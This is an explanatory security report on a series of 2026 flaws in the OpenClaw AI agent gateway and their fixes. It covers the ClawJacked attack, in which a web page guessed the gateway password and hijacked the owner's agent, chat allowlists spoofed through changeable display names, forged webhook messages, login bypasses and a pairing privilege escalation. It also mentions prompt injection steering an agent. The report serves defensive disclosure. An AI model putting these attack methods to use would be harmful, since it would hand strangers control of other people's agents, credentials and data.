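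In this case, the connection started from the machine running OpenClaw rather than from the owner's browser. The flaw, a type called server-side request forgery, let someone who could influence the tool call make that machine contact other programs on the loopback address, devices on the private network, or the internal address from which a rented cloud server obtains information about itself. The connection usually failed, but a caller who saw the error or the delay could work out which addresses were in use. If the target also used WebSockets, the caller might have been able to interact with it further.

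To exploit this flaw, an attacker had to be able to trigger tool calls, which in a typical setup only the owner and trusted automation can do. An ordinary website could not exploit it by itself. The flaw was more serious where an owner let strangers talk to an agent that had this tool. Its CVSS score of 7.6 seems high for a flaw that mostly produced failed connections.

The fix also differed from the one for the panel. The tool now accepts only a loopback address on the gateway's configured port or the remote gateway address the owner has set. It refuses any other address without a confirmation prompt. A fixed rule suits a tool call better than a prompt because the agent may be running unattended and rarely has a good reason to contact an unknown gateway.

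The restriction did not cover every way the model could supply an address. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) described a feature for forwarding message actions that could send the gateway's credentials to a loopback address the model chose. This flaw was narrower than the January one because an attacker would presumably need a program listening on the same machine to collect the credentials.

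The January mistake also recurred in the command line's setup for remote gateways, which can search for a gateway to connect to. GitLab's *GHSA-3cw3-5vxw-g2h3* (2026), published on 31 March, reports that when the setup found a gateway, it saved the address without asking the owner whether to trust it. An attacker could therefore announce a false gateway and receive the owner's credentials. GitLab's *GHSA-9f4w-67g7-mqwv* (2026), published three days later, describes a related flaw in which the setup kept the address and sent the credentials there even after the owner declined to trust it. OpenClaw fixed the second flaw in version 2026.3.31.

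## A web page that guessed the password (ClawJacked)

Version 2026.1.29 stopped web pages from silently taking the gateway's token. Four weeks later, on 26 February 2026, Oasis Security published an attack in which a page guessed the gateway's password instead. The company named the flaw ClawJacked, according to The Hacker News (2026).

The victim only had to open a malicious page in an ordinary browser while OpenClaw was running on the same machine. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes a full demonstration in which a script on an unrelated website guessed the password, logged in with full permissions and exchanged messages with the owner's agent, while the owner saw no sign of it.

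### Three exceptions for local programs

OpenClaw's developers had relaxed three checks to make tools on the owner's machine, such as the command line and the Mac app, easier to use. Luz, who reported the flaw for Oasis, showed that a web page could exploit all three relaxed checks.

The first concerned the Origin header, in which the browser sends the real address of the website making the connection. The gateway checked this header only for clients that identified themselves as the control panel or the web chat. A script on a hostile page could identify itself as the command line, and the gateway would then ignore the header.

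The second exception was automatic pairing. The gateway used only the connection's network address to decide whether a client was local, so it treated a script in the owner's browser as a local program. The script could generate a key pair and present itself as a new device, which the gateway then paired without notifying the owner.

The third was the limit on failed logins. By default, the gateway exempted the loopback address from this limit. It neither counted nor logged wrong passwords from that address, so an owner who later searched the logs would have found no record of the guessing. The documentation in OpenClaw's *fix(gateway): harden browser websocket auth chain* suggested applying the limit to local logins only for test setups and strict proxy arrangements.

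The attack needed all three flaws. With a working Origin check, the gateway would have rejected the page's connection before the first guess. A limit on failed logins would have slowed the guessing. Without automatic pairing, the script would still have needed the owner's approval after finding the password.

Once logged in, the script had administrator scopes. Since the open panels of January, the gateway had started hiding the secret fields when a client asked for its configuration, so an intruder could not copy the API keys from the reply. But according to Oasis Security, the intruder could tell the agent to search the owner's Slack history for keys or to fetch files from connected devices. The intruder could also approve further devices, and so might have kept access after the owner changed the password.

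### How long the guessing takes

In Oasis's tests, a script in the browser made more than 300 guesses a second, although each guess required a new connection and a signed reply to the gateway's challenge. The normal limit, where it applied, allowed ten attempts in 60 seconds and then locked the client out for five minutes. These figures give the longest time a script would need for lists of different lengths:

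| Passwords on the list | No limit, 300 guesses a second | Ten guesses, then a 5-minute lockout | Nine guesses a minute, no lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 seconds | 45 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 10,000 | 33 seconds | 3.5 days | 18.5 hours |
| 100,000 | 5.6 minutes | 35 days | 7.7 days |

A script that triggered the lockout each time would need 999 five-minute lockouts to finish the list of 10,000. It would finish sooner by making nine guesses a minute, which would never reach the limit. That would take 18.5 hours, still 2,000 times as long as without a limit, and the victim would have to keep the page open throughout.

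The normal limit would therefore have stopped most attacks of this kind, but it would not have protected the weakest passwords. A script could still try the 100 most common ones in 11 minutes, and people often leave a tab open longer than that.

The limit on wrong guesses was also less standard than Oasis's account suggests. Before the fix, the gateway created a limiter only if the owner had configured one. Otherwise, wrong guesses were unlimited from any address, including over the internet if the panel was reachable there.

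The missing limit made no practical difference against a long random token. OpenClaw's audit command warns about tokens shorter than 24 characters. A random token of that length, made of hexadecimal digits, has 16²⁴ possible values, or about 8 × 10²⁸. At 300 guesses a second, a script would need about 4 × 10¹⁸ years to try half of them.

A password can also be safe if it is random. Eight lowercase letters picked by a machine allow 26⁸ combinations, about 209 billion, and the script would need 11 years on average to find the right one. Oasis Security writes that a human-chosen password "doesn't stand a chance". That is true of the passwords on such lists but too strong for others. In an hour, a page could make about 1.1 million guesses, enough to cover popular passwords and many simple variations on them, but far too few to guess several unrelated words chosen at random.

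### Who was at risk

The project's advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) reproduces, lists four conditions for the attack. The gateway had to be reachable on the loopback address, as it is by default, and use a password for login. The owner had to open the attacker's page, and a script had to be able to guess the password in a feasible number of attempts.

A random token protected owners from the guessing. But if someone had already copied the token, for example through the malicious link in January, and the owner had not replaced it since, a hostile page could have used it through the same unchecked connection.

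A gateway on a different machine from the browser was also harder to take over, even with a weak password, because the browser's connection would have come from an ordinary network address, so the gateway would have prompted the owner to approve the new device.

Oasis Security's summary that "any website" could take full control is accurate about the websites but omits the password condition, which appears later in the post. The company doesn't estimate how many owners used a password rather than a token, so the number of people at risk is unknown.

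The severity ratings disagree as well. Oasis Security reports that OpenClaw's team classed the flaw as high. The advisory lists CVSS scores of 7.5 (high) under version 3 and 5.7 (medium) under version 4. NVD's *CVE-2026-32025 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists a version 4 score of 7.5 from the security company VulnCheck. The 5.7 score assumes that the attacker already has some access to the machine and that no confidential data is lost. Neither assumption fits a remote website that can read the owner's conversations, so 7.5 is the better guide. The January flaw's higher score of 8.8 is reasonable because that attack did not depend on a weak password.

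### Why the January repair left this route open

Version 2026.1.29 protected the token, but any web page could still connect to the gateway through the visitor's browser and use a valid secret obtained another way.

OpenClaw later added an Origin check that was supposed to close this second opening, but it covered only clients that identified themselves as the control panel or the web chat, which normally run in a browser. An attacker's script could avoid the check by claiming to be a different program. Even the January attack could probably have continued this way, using a token stolen earlier.

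Both repairs dealt with the attack the researchers had reported, but did not change the assumption that a connection from the loopback address comes from a program the owner has chosen to run. The exemption from the login limit and the automatic pairing relied on the same assumption, and they stayed in place until Oasis combined them.

| Part of the attack | After the January fix and the later Origin check | After the February fix |
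|---|---|---|
| Getting the secret | The panel asks before sending the token to a new address | The gateway also limits wrong guesses from browsers on the same machine |
| Connecting from another website | The gateway checks clients that call themselves the control panel or web chat | The gateway checks every direct connection that has an Origin header |
| Pairing a new device from the loopback address | Automatic for any local client, including a script in a browser | A browser client needs approval unless it is the control panel or web chat |

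### What the February fix changed

The new code checks for the Origin header, however the client identifies itself. This is a much better test because a page's script cannot remove the header that the browser adds. The command line normally sends no Origin header, so it connects as before.

The gateway now also has a separate rate limit for browser logins. It applies even if the owner has configured no limit, and it does not exempt the loopback address. It counts all local browser logins together, so opening more tabs doesn't give an attacker more guesses. The developers added automated tests for all three changes, which should catch later edits that accidentally undo one of them.

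OpenClaw exempted connections that pass through a proxy from the wider Origin check so that existing proxy setups would keep working. A page that claimed to be the command line could therefore still avoid the check on some gateways behind a proxy. OpenClaw Watch (2026), a third-party site, reports that version 2026.3.11 closed this gap for gateways that rely on a trusted proxy to identify the user.

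The Origin check also still accepted pages served from the owner's own machine. Such a page could identify itself as the control panel and have its device paired automatically, but it first needed the right password, and its guesses were now limited. A weak password was still a danger if a program on the machine served a page that an outsider could tamper with.

Ordinary local programs, which send no Origin header, kept their exemption from the login limit. The exemption is harder to defend on a shared computer, because a program running under another person's account also connects from the loopback address but may not be able to read the gateway's files. The owner can turn off the exemption in the gateway's settings.

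The patch changed how the gateway handles new connections, but it did not remove devices that an attacker had already paired. Because there was no log of the failed guesses, an unfamiliar device in the paired list may have been the clearest sign of a break-in.

### A fix within a day, then confusion over its number

Oasis reported the flaw privately, with working attack code and an analysis of the cause. OpenClaw's maintainers fixed it in less than 24 hours, about half the time they had needed in January.

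News reports disagree about which version contains the fix. SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Vulnerability Allowed Websites to Hijack AI Agents* and The Hacker News give 2026.2.25, while Paganini's *ClawJacked flaw exposed OpenClaw users to data theft* (2026) and Techzine's *Flaw in OpenClaw allows complete takeover of AI agent* give 2026.2.26.

The fix came in version 2026.2.25. OpenClaw's release notes for that version list all three changes and credit Luz with the report, and the advisory gives 2026.2.24 as the last vulnerable version. The reports that named 2026.2.26 may have confused the version number with the release date, which The Hacker News gives as 26 February. OpenClaw published 2026.2.26 soon afterwards with more security fixes, so readers who installed that version because of the mistaken reports were also protected.

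Oasis published its findings on the day the maintainers released the fix, so most owners had no time to install it before the method became public. Anyone who read the technical report could have rebuilt the attack, because it explains each step and names the exceptions involved.

The flaw had no CVE number of its own in the public catalogue until CVE-2026-32025 appeared on 19 March, three weeks later. In the meantime, some writers used the January flaw's number for it. Hackread's *ClawJacked Vulnerability in OpenClaw Could Let Websites Hijack AI Agents*, for instance, calls it CVE-2026-25253.

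This mistake is more dangerous than the one about the version. Notices about the January flaw, such as the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, correctly give 2026.1.29 as the fixed version. An owner who looked up the wrong CVE number in March could have concluded that a gateway from early February was safe from ClawJacked, even though a web page could still guess its password.

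### What browsers do about local connections now

In February, Chrome and Edge let a public page open a WebSocket to the visitor's own machine without asking. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026), dated 19 February, a week before Oasis's report, proposed a permission prompt for such connections after several delays. Chrome's developers had to consider sites that connect to local programs for good reasons, although Chrome's usage counter put these connections at only about 0.1 per cent. Some of them came from sites that probe a visitor's machine to detect fraud.

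Google added the prompt in *Chrome 147* (2026), released on 7 April. A public website now needs the user's permission to open a WebSocket to a local address, and only pages with an encrypted connection can request it. Edge uses the same code and, according to Luz, follows Chrome's behaviour here, so it probably has the same protection.

Firefox took until August. Luz wrote that in February its prompt already covered WebSockets for users who had chosen strict tracking protection, but Mozilla's bug report for the change casts doubt on this. In it, smayya, in *[LNA] Enable LNA Restrictions for Websockets*, describes switching on a setting to make the browser apply its local network rules to WebSocket connections, which it had been skipping. Users with strict protection may therefore have been as exposed to ClawJacked as everyone else.

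Firefox 153 turned on the restrictions for all users on 21 July, but they still did not cover WebSockets (Mozilla, *Firefox Release Notes*, 2026). Version 154 extended them to WebSockets on 18 August (Brinkmann, *Firefox 154.0 is out with improved protections, local backups and translations*, 2026).

In February, Luz called Safari the exception because it refused the connection outright, but it did so only if the hostile page used encryption. Mohanathas (2017) had asked Safari's developers to let encrypted pages load content from the visitor's own machine. In the discussion of that request, a developer wrote in March 2026 that he had to serve his site to Safari users without encryption so that it could reach a program on their machines over a WebSocket. An attacker can do the same. Another contributor noted in August that every major browser except Safari now restricted local connections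 by permission.

In the same discussion, John Wilander, who works on Safari's engine, objected to prompts, arguing that ordinary users cannot judge what it means to let a website contact their machine. He preferred narrower limits, such as allowing a site to use only one port. His objection has some force, since a prompt in Chrome or Firefox covers local access in general and cannot show the user that an agent with access to their email is listening. But Safari had shipped neither a prompt nor an alternative by August.

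Browsers usually update themselves, so the prompts also help owners who never updated the gateway. Someone who still runs version 2026.2.24 with a weak password can now stop the attack in Chrome or Firefox by refusing permission. In Safari, an unencrypted page may still be able to connect without a permission prompt.

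## Chat senders mistaken for the owner

An outsider can message the agent's account on Telegram or Slack without the gateway's password or a connection to its port. The adapter for that service checks whether the agent may act on the message. If the adapter wrongly identifies a stranger as someone the owner has approved, the stranger can use every tool the agent offers that person.

The owner sets a policy for each chat app. For private messages, the gateway can admit only people on the allowlist, offer strangers a pairing code, admit everyone or ignore everyone. According to OpenClaw's documentation, pairing codes expire after an hour, and each app can have at most three requests awaiting approval. In group chats, the agent by default responds only in groups on the owner's list. The gateway applies the same rule if an app has no settings.

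Chat services usually give an adapter at least two identifiers to compare with the allowlist: a permanent ID that the service assigns to the account, and a name that other people see. Only the ID shows that a message comes from the same account as before, because anyone may be able to choose a matching name. But owners know their contacts by name and would rather type "alice" than look up a nine-digit number.

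### "alice" on Nextcloud Talk

Nextcloud Talk is the chat service in Nextcloud, software that organisations use to host their own files. Each message includes the sender's permanent account ID and a display name that the sender can change. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw's adapter compared both with the allowlist and accepted a match on either.

Suppose the owner adds "alice" to the allowlist to admit a colleague whose account ID is `alice`. Another user, whose account ID is `mallory`, changes their display name to "alice" and messages the agent. The adapter doesn't find `mallory` on the list, but it then checks the display name, finds "alice" and lets the message through. The agent treats Mallory's request as it would treat Alice's, and Mallory never needs Alice's password. Alice's own messages still work, so neither she nor the owner has an obvious reason to suspect anything.

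The developers had accepted names on purpose, as a convenience. Their code recorded whether a sender had matched by ID or by name. The automated tests confirmed that matching by name worked, but nobody had tested whether it was safe.

The developers fixed the flaw by no longer passing the display name to the function that checks the allowlist. The programming language's type checker now reports an error in any other code that still expects a match by name. OSV's *Nextcloud Talk allowlist bypass via actor.name display name spoofing* (2026) lists versions of the adapter up to 2026.2.2 as vulnerable and 2026.2.6 as fixed. Only owners who had installed this adapter, a separate plugin, were at risk.

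The repair changed how the adapter recognised people but not how it recognised rooms. GitLab's *Nextcloud Talk room allowlist matched colliding room names* (2026) records that the adapter matched approved rooms by name, which two rooms can share, instead of by permanent identifier. GitHub (2026) rates this second flaw as low severity and gives 2026.3.22 as the fixed version.

### Telegram usernames that change hands

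Telegram gives every account a permanent number and lets its holder register a username such as @alice, which can later be released or transferred to another account. If an owner has allowed @alice and she gives up the name, whoever claims it next gets her access to the agent, even though the owner's settings have not changed.

Only one account can hold a Telegram username at a time, so an attacker cannot copy a listed name as they can on Nextcloud. They have to wait for the name to become free or persuade its holder to give it up. VulnCheck's *Identity Spoofing via Mutable Username in Telegram Allowlist Authorization* lists all versions before 2026.2.14 as vulnerable and credits Vincent Koc with the report.

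The severity scores do not reflect this difference well. Under CVSS version 4, OSV's *OpenClaw Telegram allowlist authorization accepted mutable usernames* (2026) gives the Telegram flaw 6.9 (medium), while the Nextcloud flaw has 9.3 (critical). Both flaws are rated equally easy to exploit, and the scores differ only because the assumed harm is low for Telegram and high for Nextcloud. But the harm depends on which tools the agent has, not on the chat app a stranger uses to reach it.

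The adapter now accepts only numeric IDs. Before the change, one of the project's automated tests checked that the agent responded to a group message from someone listed by username, and it passed. Suwansathit and colleagues report that the developers renamed the test and reversed its expected result, so it now fails if the adapter accepts such a message.

This stricter rule would have locked out legitimate contacts whom owners had listed by username. The developers therefore extended a repair command, `openclaw doctor --fix`, so that it looks up each listed username on Telegram and replaces it with the account's numeric ID. GCVE (2026) notes that the command needs the owner's Telegram bot credential and may not find every account. A separate security audit command warns about any entries that are still not numeric.

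The repair command can find only the account that holds a username now. If @alice already belonged to a stranger, the command would presumably write the stranger's number into the allowlist and make their access permanent. An owner with old entries should therefore confirm each number with its intended holder.

### Webhooks and forged messages

A permanent ID is useful only if the message comes from the chat service. Some adapters check the service for new messages at intervals. Others use a webhook, a web request that the service sends to the gateway each time a message arrives. The service must be able to reach the webhook's address over the internet, so other people usually can too, and they can put any sender ID in the requests they send there.

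Many services prevent this by signing their requests. In a common scheme, the service and the gateway share a secret, which the service uses to compute a short code from the contents of each request. The service sends the code with the request, and the gateway repeats the calculation and rejects the request if the results differ. An outsider without the secret cannot produce a valid code for a forged or altered request. Other services sign with a private key, and the gateway checks the signature with the matching public key.

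Telegram uses a simpler method, sending a fixed secret with each request. GitLab reports that if the owner had not set this secret, the gateway accepted requests without one. An attacker could then forge a message from an approved numeric ID, so switching from usernames to numeric IDs could not prevent the attack. Telegram webhooks are off by default, so this affected only owners who had turned them on and whose webhook address an attacker could reach. In a related flaw, the gateway could ignore a secret that the owner had set for an individual account.

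The adapter for Telnyx, a phone service, had a similar flaw. It needed Telnyx's public key to check signatures, but it accepted unsigned requests if the owner had not entered the key. A gateway should refuse any request whose signature it cannot check, because the request may be forged. The flaw affected owners who had enabled OpenClaw's voice-call plugin and made its webhook reachable from outside.

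The same plugin supports Twilio, another phone service. The plugin had an option to make webhooks work with the free version of ngrok, which gives a program on a home computer a public address. With this option on, the plugin could accept Twilio requests without a valid signature. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute this to an exception for loopback connections, which come from the same machine. ngrok's own program typically runs on the gateway's machine and forwards requests from there, so the exception could cover requests from the internet, which most needed checking.

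The developers' documentation called the Twilio option "less secure", so owners who read it had some warning. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that it should have said "incorrect". They have a point, because a signature check that accepts forged requests doesn't work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* credits the security company Endor Labs with finding both phone flaws and gives scores of 7.5 for Telnyx and 6.5 for Twilio.

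OpenClaw's adapter for BlueBubbles, a program that relays Apple's iMessages from a Mac, also had a loopback exception, CVE-2026-29613. The adapter was supposed to check a password on each webhook request. According to GitLab's *OpenClaw has a webhook auth bypass* (2026), it skipped this check for connections from the loopback address, so it accepted those requests even with a wrong password or none.

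As with the open control panels in January, a reverse proxy on the same machine made outside requests look local, so anyone who could reach the proxy could send the agent fake messages and reactions. OpenClaw removed the exception for local requests in version 2026.2.12.

The flaw's CVSS score of 7.5 is based on the assumption that an attacker can read confidential data but cannot change anything, even though the flaw mainly let outsiders insert messages. The score may therefore understate the danger on a gateway whose agent can run commands or send email.

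### How often adapters trusted a changeable name

Suwansathit and colleagues examined two sets of advisories. Their detailed analysis covers the 35 about chat adapters in a sample from February 2026. Of these, 13 concerned allowlists that relied on changeable names, and 10 concerned webhook checks. The other 12 concerned adapters that leaked credentials, for example into log files, or passed unsafe content to the agent.

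By mid-April, the number of advisories about adapters had risen to 119, a quarter of all those in the study. The study attributes this larger set to "a single recurring root cause", the use of changeable names, but only 37 per cent of its February sample fits that description. It does not sort the larger set into the same three groups, so the number of name flaws among the 119 is unknown.

Even the 13 may include a different kind of error. The study lists an iMessage advisory among them, but the iMessage allowlist flaw in GitLab's database does not involve names. That flaw caused people the owner had approved for private chats to be treated as approved in groups too.

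On 24 February, OpenClaw tried to deal with changeable names in several adapters at once. OpenClaw's *make allowFrom id-only by default with dangerous name opt-in*, a change to the code and documentation, made permanent IDs the default on Discord, Slack, Google Chat, Microsoft Teams and Mattermost. On Google Chat, the changeable "name" was an email address. IRC, an older chat system, has no permanent account numbers, so the owner now has to list a nickname together with the user and host names behind it.

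Owners can restore the old behaviour with the setting `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`. The project no longer accepts reports based only on the fact that such a setting weakens security, which is reasonable because the name makes the risk clear. The same change also corrected the documentation, where sample configurations had listed Discord users by name. Owners who copied that format were following the project's advice.

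The mistake recurred, and OpenClaw fixed more cases in May. Public notices in the following weeks included OSV's *Slack allowFrom could bind to mutable display names* (2026), *Privilege Escalation via Mutable Discord Display Names in allowFrom* (2026) and, for the Vietnamese chat app Zalo, *Mutable Display Name Binding in Zalo allowFrom Policy* (2026).

OpenClaw's adapter for Matrix, a chat network made up of many independent servers, needed a second repair. GCVE reports that the adapter at first accepted display names and ignored which server an account belonged to, so a user called alice on any server could pass for the approved alice. OpenClaw fixed this in February, but OSV's *Privilege Escalation via Mutable Display Names in Matrix allowFrom* (2026) describes another flaw that let a display name match the allowlist.

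| Adapter | What could match the allowlist | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix | Display name, or username from any server | 2026.2.2 |
| Nextcloud Talk | Display name | 2026.2.6 |
| Telegram | Username | 2026.2.14 |
| Nextcloud Talk | Room name | 2026.3.22 |
| Slack | Display name | 2026.5.3 |
| Zalo | Display name | 2026.5.3 |
| Discord | Display name | 2026.5.7 |
| Matrix | Display name | 2026.5.7 |

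The February change covered Slack and Discord, but not Matrix or Zalo. VPN Central's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* attributes the weakness in Slack to how the gateway set up the allowlist. Slack's adapter converts the names an owner has entered into IDs when it starts. If an attacker has taken a listed name by then, the adapter may put the attacker's ID on the list. Later checks compare permanent IDs, as intended, but would then admit the attacker.

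A later OpenClaw change, *require ids for slack and msteams allowlists*, tightened part of this process. On Teams, the gateway now ignores team and channel names that it could not turn into IDs, unless the owner has allowed matching by name. It still looks up names at startup if it has permission. Owners can avoid the risk by entering the IDs themselves. OSV also recommended this for Slack until owners installed the fix.

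### The case for one shared check

Suwansathit and colleagues blame the design of the adapters more than the developers who wrote them. Each developer worked from a single chat service's documentation and decided separately which field to trust. Every affected service documented which identifiers were permanent, but OpenClaw did not require developers to check.

The study proposes one shared function that identifies the sender for every adapter and another that verifies webhooks. A new adapter would have to use both, and its webhook check would have to pass a common set of tests. According to the study, the shared identity function would have prevented all 13 name flaws in the sample.

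Their case is strongest for webhooks. A common test can send every adapter unsigned requests, with and without a configured secret and from the loopback address, and fail any adapter that accepts one. This test would probably have caught the Telnyx, Telegram and BlueBubbles flaws before release.

The claim is slightly overstated for sender identity. Someone still has to tell the shared function which field is permanent on each service, and this is the decision that developers got wrong. They would at least have to make it openly, where reviewers know to look. A shared comparison also wouldn't have stopped the Slack flaw if the wrong ID was already on the list. To prevent that, the project would need a common rule for turning names into IDs, perhaps one that requires the owner to confirm the account found.

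The drawback of a shared function is that a mistake in it would affect every chat app at once, whereas the Nextcloud flaw affected only people who used Nextcloud. But developers could fix the mistake once for all the apps, instead of waiting for researchers to report the same error in one adapter after another.

### Slack and Microsoft Teams in September 2026

Two more allowlist flaws entered the public catalogue on 26 September. OffSeq's *Missing Authorization in openclaw slack* (2026) describes one of them, CVE-2026-100575, which has a CVSS score of 8.7. Before version 2026.8.1, the adapter did not properly enforce the sender allowlist in private Slack conversations with more than two participants. If an owner had allowed only themselves but shared such a conversation with the agent and two colleagues, the colleagues could give the agent instructions and use its tools.

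The second flaw, CVE-2026-100582, let the agent read channels its owner had excluded. OffSeq's *Missing Authorization in openclaw msteams* (2026) reports that the Teams adapter did not apply the owner's channel restrictions when a request named a specific channel. The adapters for Feishu (a workplace chat app), Matrix and Google Chat had the same flaw. A person with limited access, or an agent misled by prompt injection, could retrieve messages and member details from excluded channels, but only what the agent's own account on the service could see. This flaw scores 7.1, and OpenClaw also fixed it in version 2026.8.1.

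Neither flaw involves the earlier mistake about names. The Slack adapter failed to apply the list to a colleague's messages. It did not confuse the colleague with the owner, so using permanent IDs would have made no difference.

Both flaws do resemble a series of earlier ones in which an adapter checked most messages but missed one kind:

- In February, OSV's *Slack system events bypass sender authorization in member and message subtype handlers* described missing sender checks on notices about edited messages and people joining a channel.
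- In March, GitLab's *Slack interactive callbacks could skip configured sender checks in some shared-workspace flows* (2026) reported the same omission for button presses and forms.
- In July, GitLab's *Telegram interactive callbacks could skip commands.allowFrom* (2026) described a Telegram flaw in which a button press could count as coming from an approved sender before the gateway had consulted the list for commands.

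The flaw in reading channels closely resembled an earlier one, CVE-2026-53815. Corgea's *Message read actions could skip channel allowlist checks* describes how requests to read messages bypassed the channel check applied to normal delivery. Vulners' *Channel Allowlist Bypass in Message Read Actions* lists versions before 2026.5.19 as vulnerable. The September entry shows that four adapters still had a similar gap after that fix.

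These cases support the argument for a shared check, but a shared function protects only the code that calls it, and a developer who adds a new kind of message can forget the call. The gateway would be safer if it ran the check itself before accepting anything from an adapter and refused messages without a verified sender. Requests to read a channel would need a similar check where the adapter fetches the messages.

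The fix for both September flaws was available before their catalogue entries appeared. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), dated 21 September, already lists 2026.8.1 as a stable release. It also lists a long-term support version, 2026.7.33, which falls within the range that OffSeq gives as vulnerable, so owners who use that version may not have the Slack and Teams fixes.

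## Login checks that missed a route, and pairing that gave too much

The Slack and Teams adapters had sound allowlists but did not apply them to every kind of message. Between February and April 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers fixed similar gaps in the gateway's own login. Clients can reach the gateway over a WebSocket, through ordinary web requests to many addresses, or across a private network that itself identifies the caller. The login check has to cover all of these routes, but several times it missed one.

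### A token nobody had verified

The Tailscale service joins a person's or company's devices into a private network, called a tailnet, wherever the devices are. Its Serve feature lets an owner open the control panel from a phone without putting the gateway on the public internet. Tailscale identifies the user each device belongs to, so OpenClaw can accept that identity instead of a token or password.

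The gateway was also supposed to let a client omit its device identity, and so skip pairing, only if the client knew the gateway's shared secret. OSV's *GHSA-rv39-79c4-7459* (2026), the notice for CVE-2026-28472, shows that the code checked whether the client had sent a token but not whether the token was correct.

This did no harm in an ordinary login, because the gateway then checked the token and rejected an invalid one. With Tailscale login, the gateway could accept the connection based on the Tailscale identity alone, without checking the token. Someone on the tailnet could therefore send a meaningless token and connect without the owner's approval. In some versions and configurations, that person gained operator access.

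Since the fix, a client can skip the device check only if the gateway has verified its token or password. A client that logs in through Tailscale alone must present a device identity.

In March, a researcher called coygeek reported the same mistake in the limit on failed password attempts. According to *Eight Critical Bugs, One Day*, a 2026 post on Wu Long's blog, the gateway applied that limit only to clients that sent no device identity. A client that sent one, even a false one, could keep guessing passwords indefinitely. In both cases, the code relied on a field that any client can set to any value.

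### Tailscale login on ordinary web requests

OpenClaw's developers intended Tailscale login for the control panel's WebSocket. GitLab's *GHSA-hff7-ccv5-52f8* (2026) records that the gateway also accepted it on ordinary web requests (CVE-2026-32045). When Tailscale login was on, someone on the trusted network could make these requests without the token or password the owner had set.

OpenClaw's *Tailscale* now describes a much narrower rule. The gateway uses the Tailscale program on its own machine to look up which user the sender's address belongs to, then compares that user with the name in the request. It does this only for the control panel's WebSocket and for requests to view profile pictures. All other web routes, including the one for invoking tools, require the gateway's normal login.

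The gateway also opens a separate port for Tailscale traffic, and Tailscale headers that arrive anywhere else do not count as a login. This should prevent another flaw that coygeek reported, in which the gateway skipped the token check if a header named a Tailscale address. Any client could write that header.

### One address with several spellings

Plugins can add their own web addresses to the gateway, and those that begin with `/api/channels` were supposed to require a login. But a client can write the same address in different ways, such as by using capital letters, replacing characters with numeric codes, or adding steps that lead up a folder and back down. Many programs convert an address to a standard form before they act on it.

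GCVE's *GHSA-8J2W-6FMM-M587* (2026) describes CVE-2026-32031, a flaw that let requests bypass the gateway's login check. The gateway compared each address with the protected prefix exactly as it arrived, but a plugin could convert the address before reading it. If a request wrote a protected address with capital letters or coded characters, the gateway found no match and did not ask for a login. The plugin then converted the address to the protected one and answered. The attacker needed no credentials but had to be able to reach the gateway, and the owner had to be running a plugin that converted addresses in this way.

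OSV's *GHSA-mwxv-35wr-4vvj* (2026) covers the same mismatch for addresses with folder steps, under the number CVE-2026-32036. The two notices are separate reports of one underlying mistake, not a fix and its correction. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.26* credits tdjackey with reporting the flaw involving capitals and codes, and OSV credits zpbrent with reporting the one involving folder steps. Both flaws affect every version up to 2026.2.25, and version 2026.2.26 fixed both.

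GCVE's *GHSA-V865-P3GQ-HW6M* (2026) describes a third flaw, CVE-2026-32004, which remained in version 2026.3.1 after both repairs. An attacker could encode the characters of an address several times, so that the gateway's login check and the plugin's routing decoded it a different number of times and resolved it to different destinations.

In version 2026.3.2, the gateway decodes an address repeatedly until it stops changing. It refuses the request if the address is malformed or still changing after a fixed number of rounds. The developers also stopped relying on the spelling of the address alone, and now require every plugin route to declare which login it needs, with no default. The second repair is more durable because a developer who adds a route has to decide who may use it, whereas a list of suspicious spellings is likely to miss one.

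### Settings readable without a login

The control panel needs some settings from the gateway when it starts. Only logged-in panel sessions were supposed to receive them, but the address that supplied them did not require a token (CVE-2026-44994). The developers may have left this address open because a web panel has to load its login page before anyone can log in.

OSV's *CVE-2026-44994* (2026) calls some of the settings sensitive without naming them, so it is unclear what a stranger could learn. The severity score assumes a limited loss of confidential data and an attack that depends on some condition beyond reaching the gateway.

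The scores for these six flaws come from several organisations and from two versions of the CVSS formula:

| Flaw | CVSS version 3 | CVSS version 4 | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified token skips the device check (CVE-2026-28472) | 9.8 | 9.3 | 2026.2.2 |
| Tailscale login on web requests (CVE-2026-32045) | 5.3 | 8.2 | 2026.2.21 |
| Address with capitals or codes (CVE-2026-32031) | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2026.2.26 |
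| Address with folder steps (CVE-2026-32036) | 6.5 | 8.3 | 2026.2.26 |
| Address encoded several times (CVE-2026-32004) | 6.5 | 8.3 | 2026.3.2 |
| Start-up settings without login (CVE-2026-44994) | None given | 6.3 | 2026.4.22 |

GitLab scored the flaw in Tailscale login on web requests at 5.3, assuming that an attacker could change a little but read nothing. OSV's *CVE-2026-32045* (2026) gives it 8.2, based on the assumption that an attacker could read a great deal but not change anything. Neither seems right for a gateway whose web routes can both return data and invoke tools.

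The severity score of 9.8 for the device check flaw is too high for most owners. That score is meant for a flaw that anyone on the network could exploit without special conditions, but this one could be exploited only if the gateway accepted Tailscale logins and the attacker could get one.

### Who is calling and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization decides what that caller may do. Suppose an owner pairs a tablet with the gateway and gives it only the scope `operator.pairing`, so that the family can use it to add their phones. When the tablet connects, it authenticates itself by signing the gateway's challenge to prove which device it is. If someone then uses the tablet to approve administrator access for a laptop, the gateway's authorization check has to look up the tablet's scopes and refuse.

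OpenClaw patched a pairing flaw, CVE-2026-33579, at the end of March. Before the patch, the gateway identified the caller but did not limit what the caller could approve. Callers were supposed to approve devices only for scopes they held themselves. Without that limit, the family tablet could approve a new device as an administrator, and whoever had that device would control the gateway.

OpenClaw's developers had already repaired the rule once. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-30535 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) describes a flaw in the request that clients normally send to approve a device. In version 2026.3.22, the developers passed the approver's scopes to the function that completes the pairing, which then rejected any device that asked for scopes the approver did not have.

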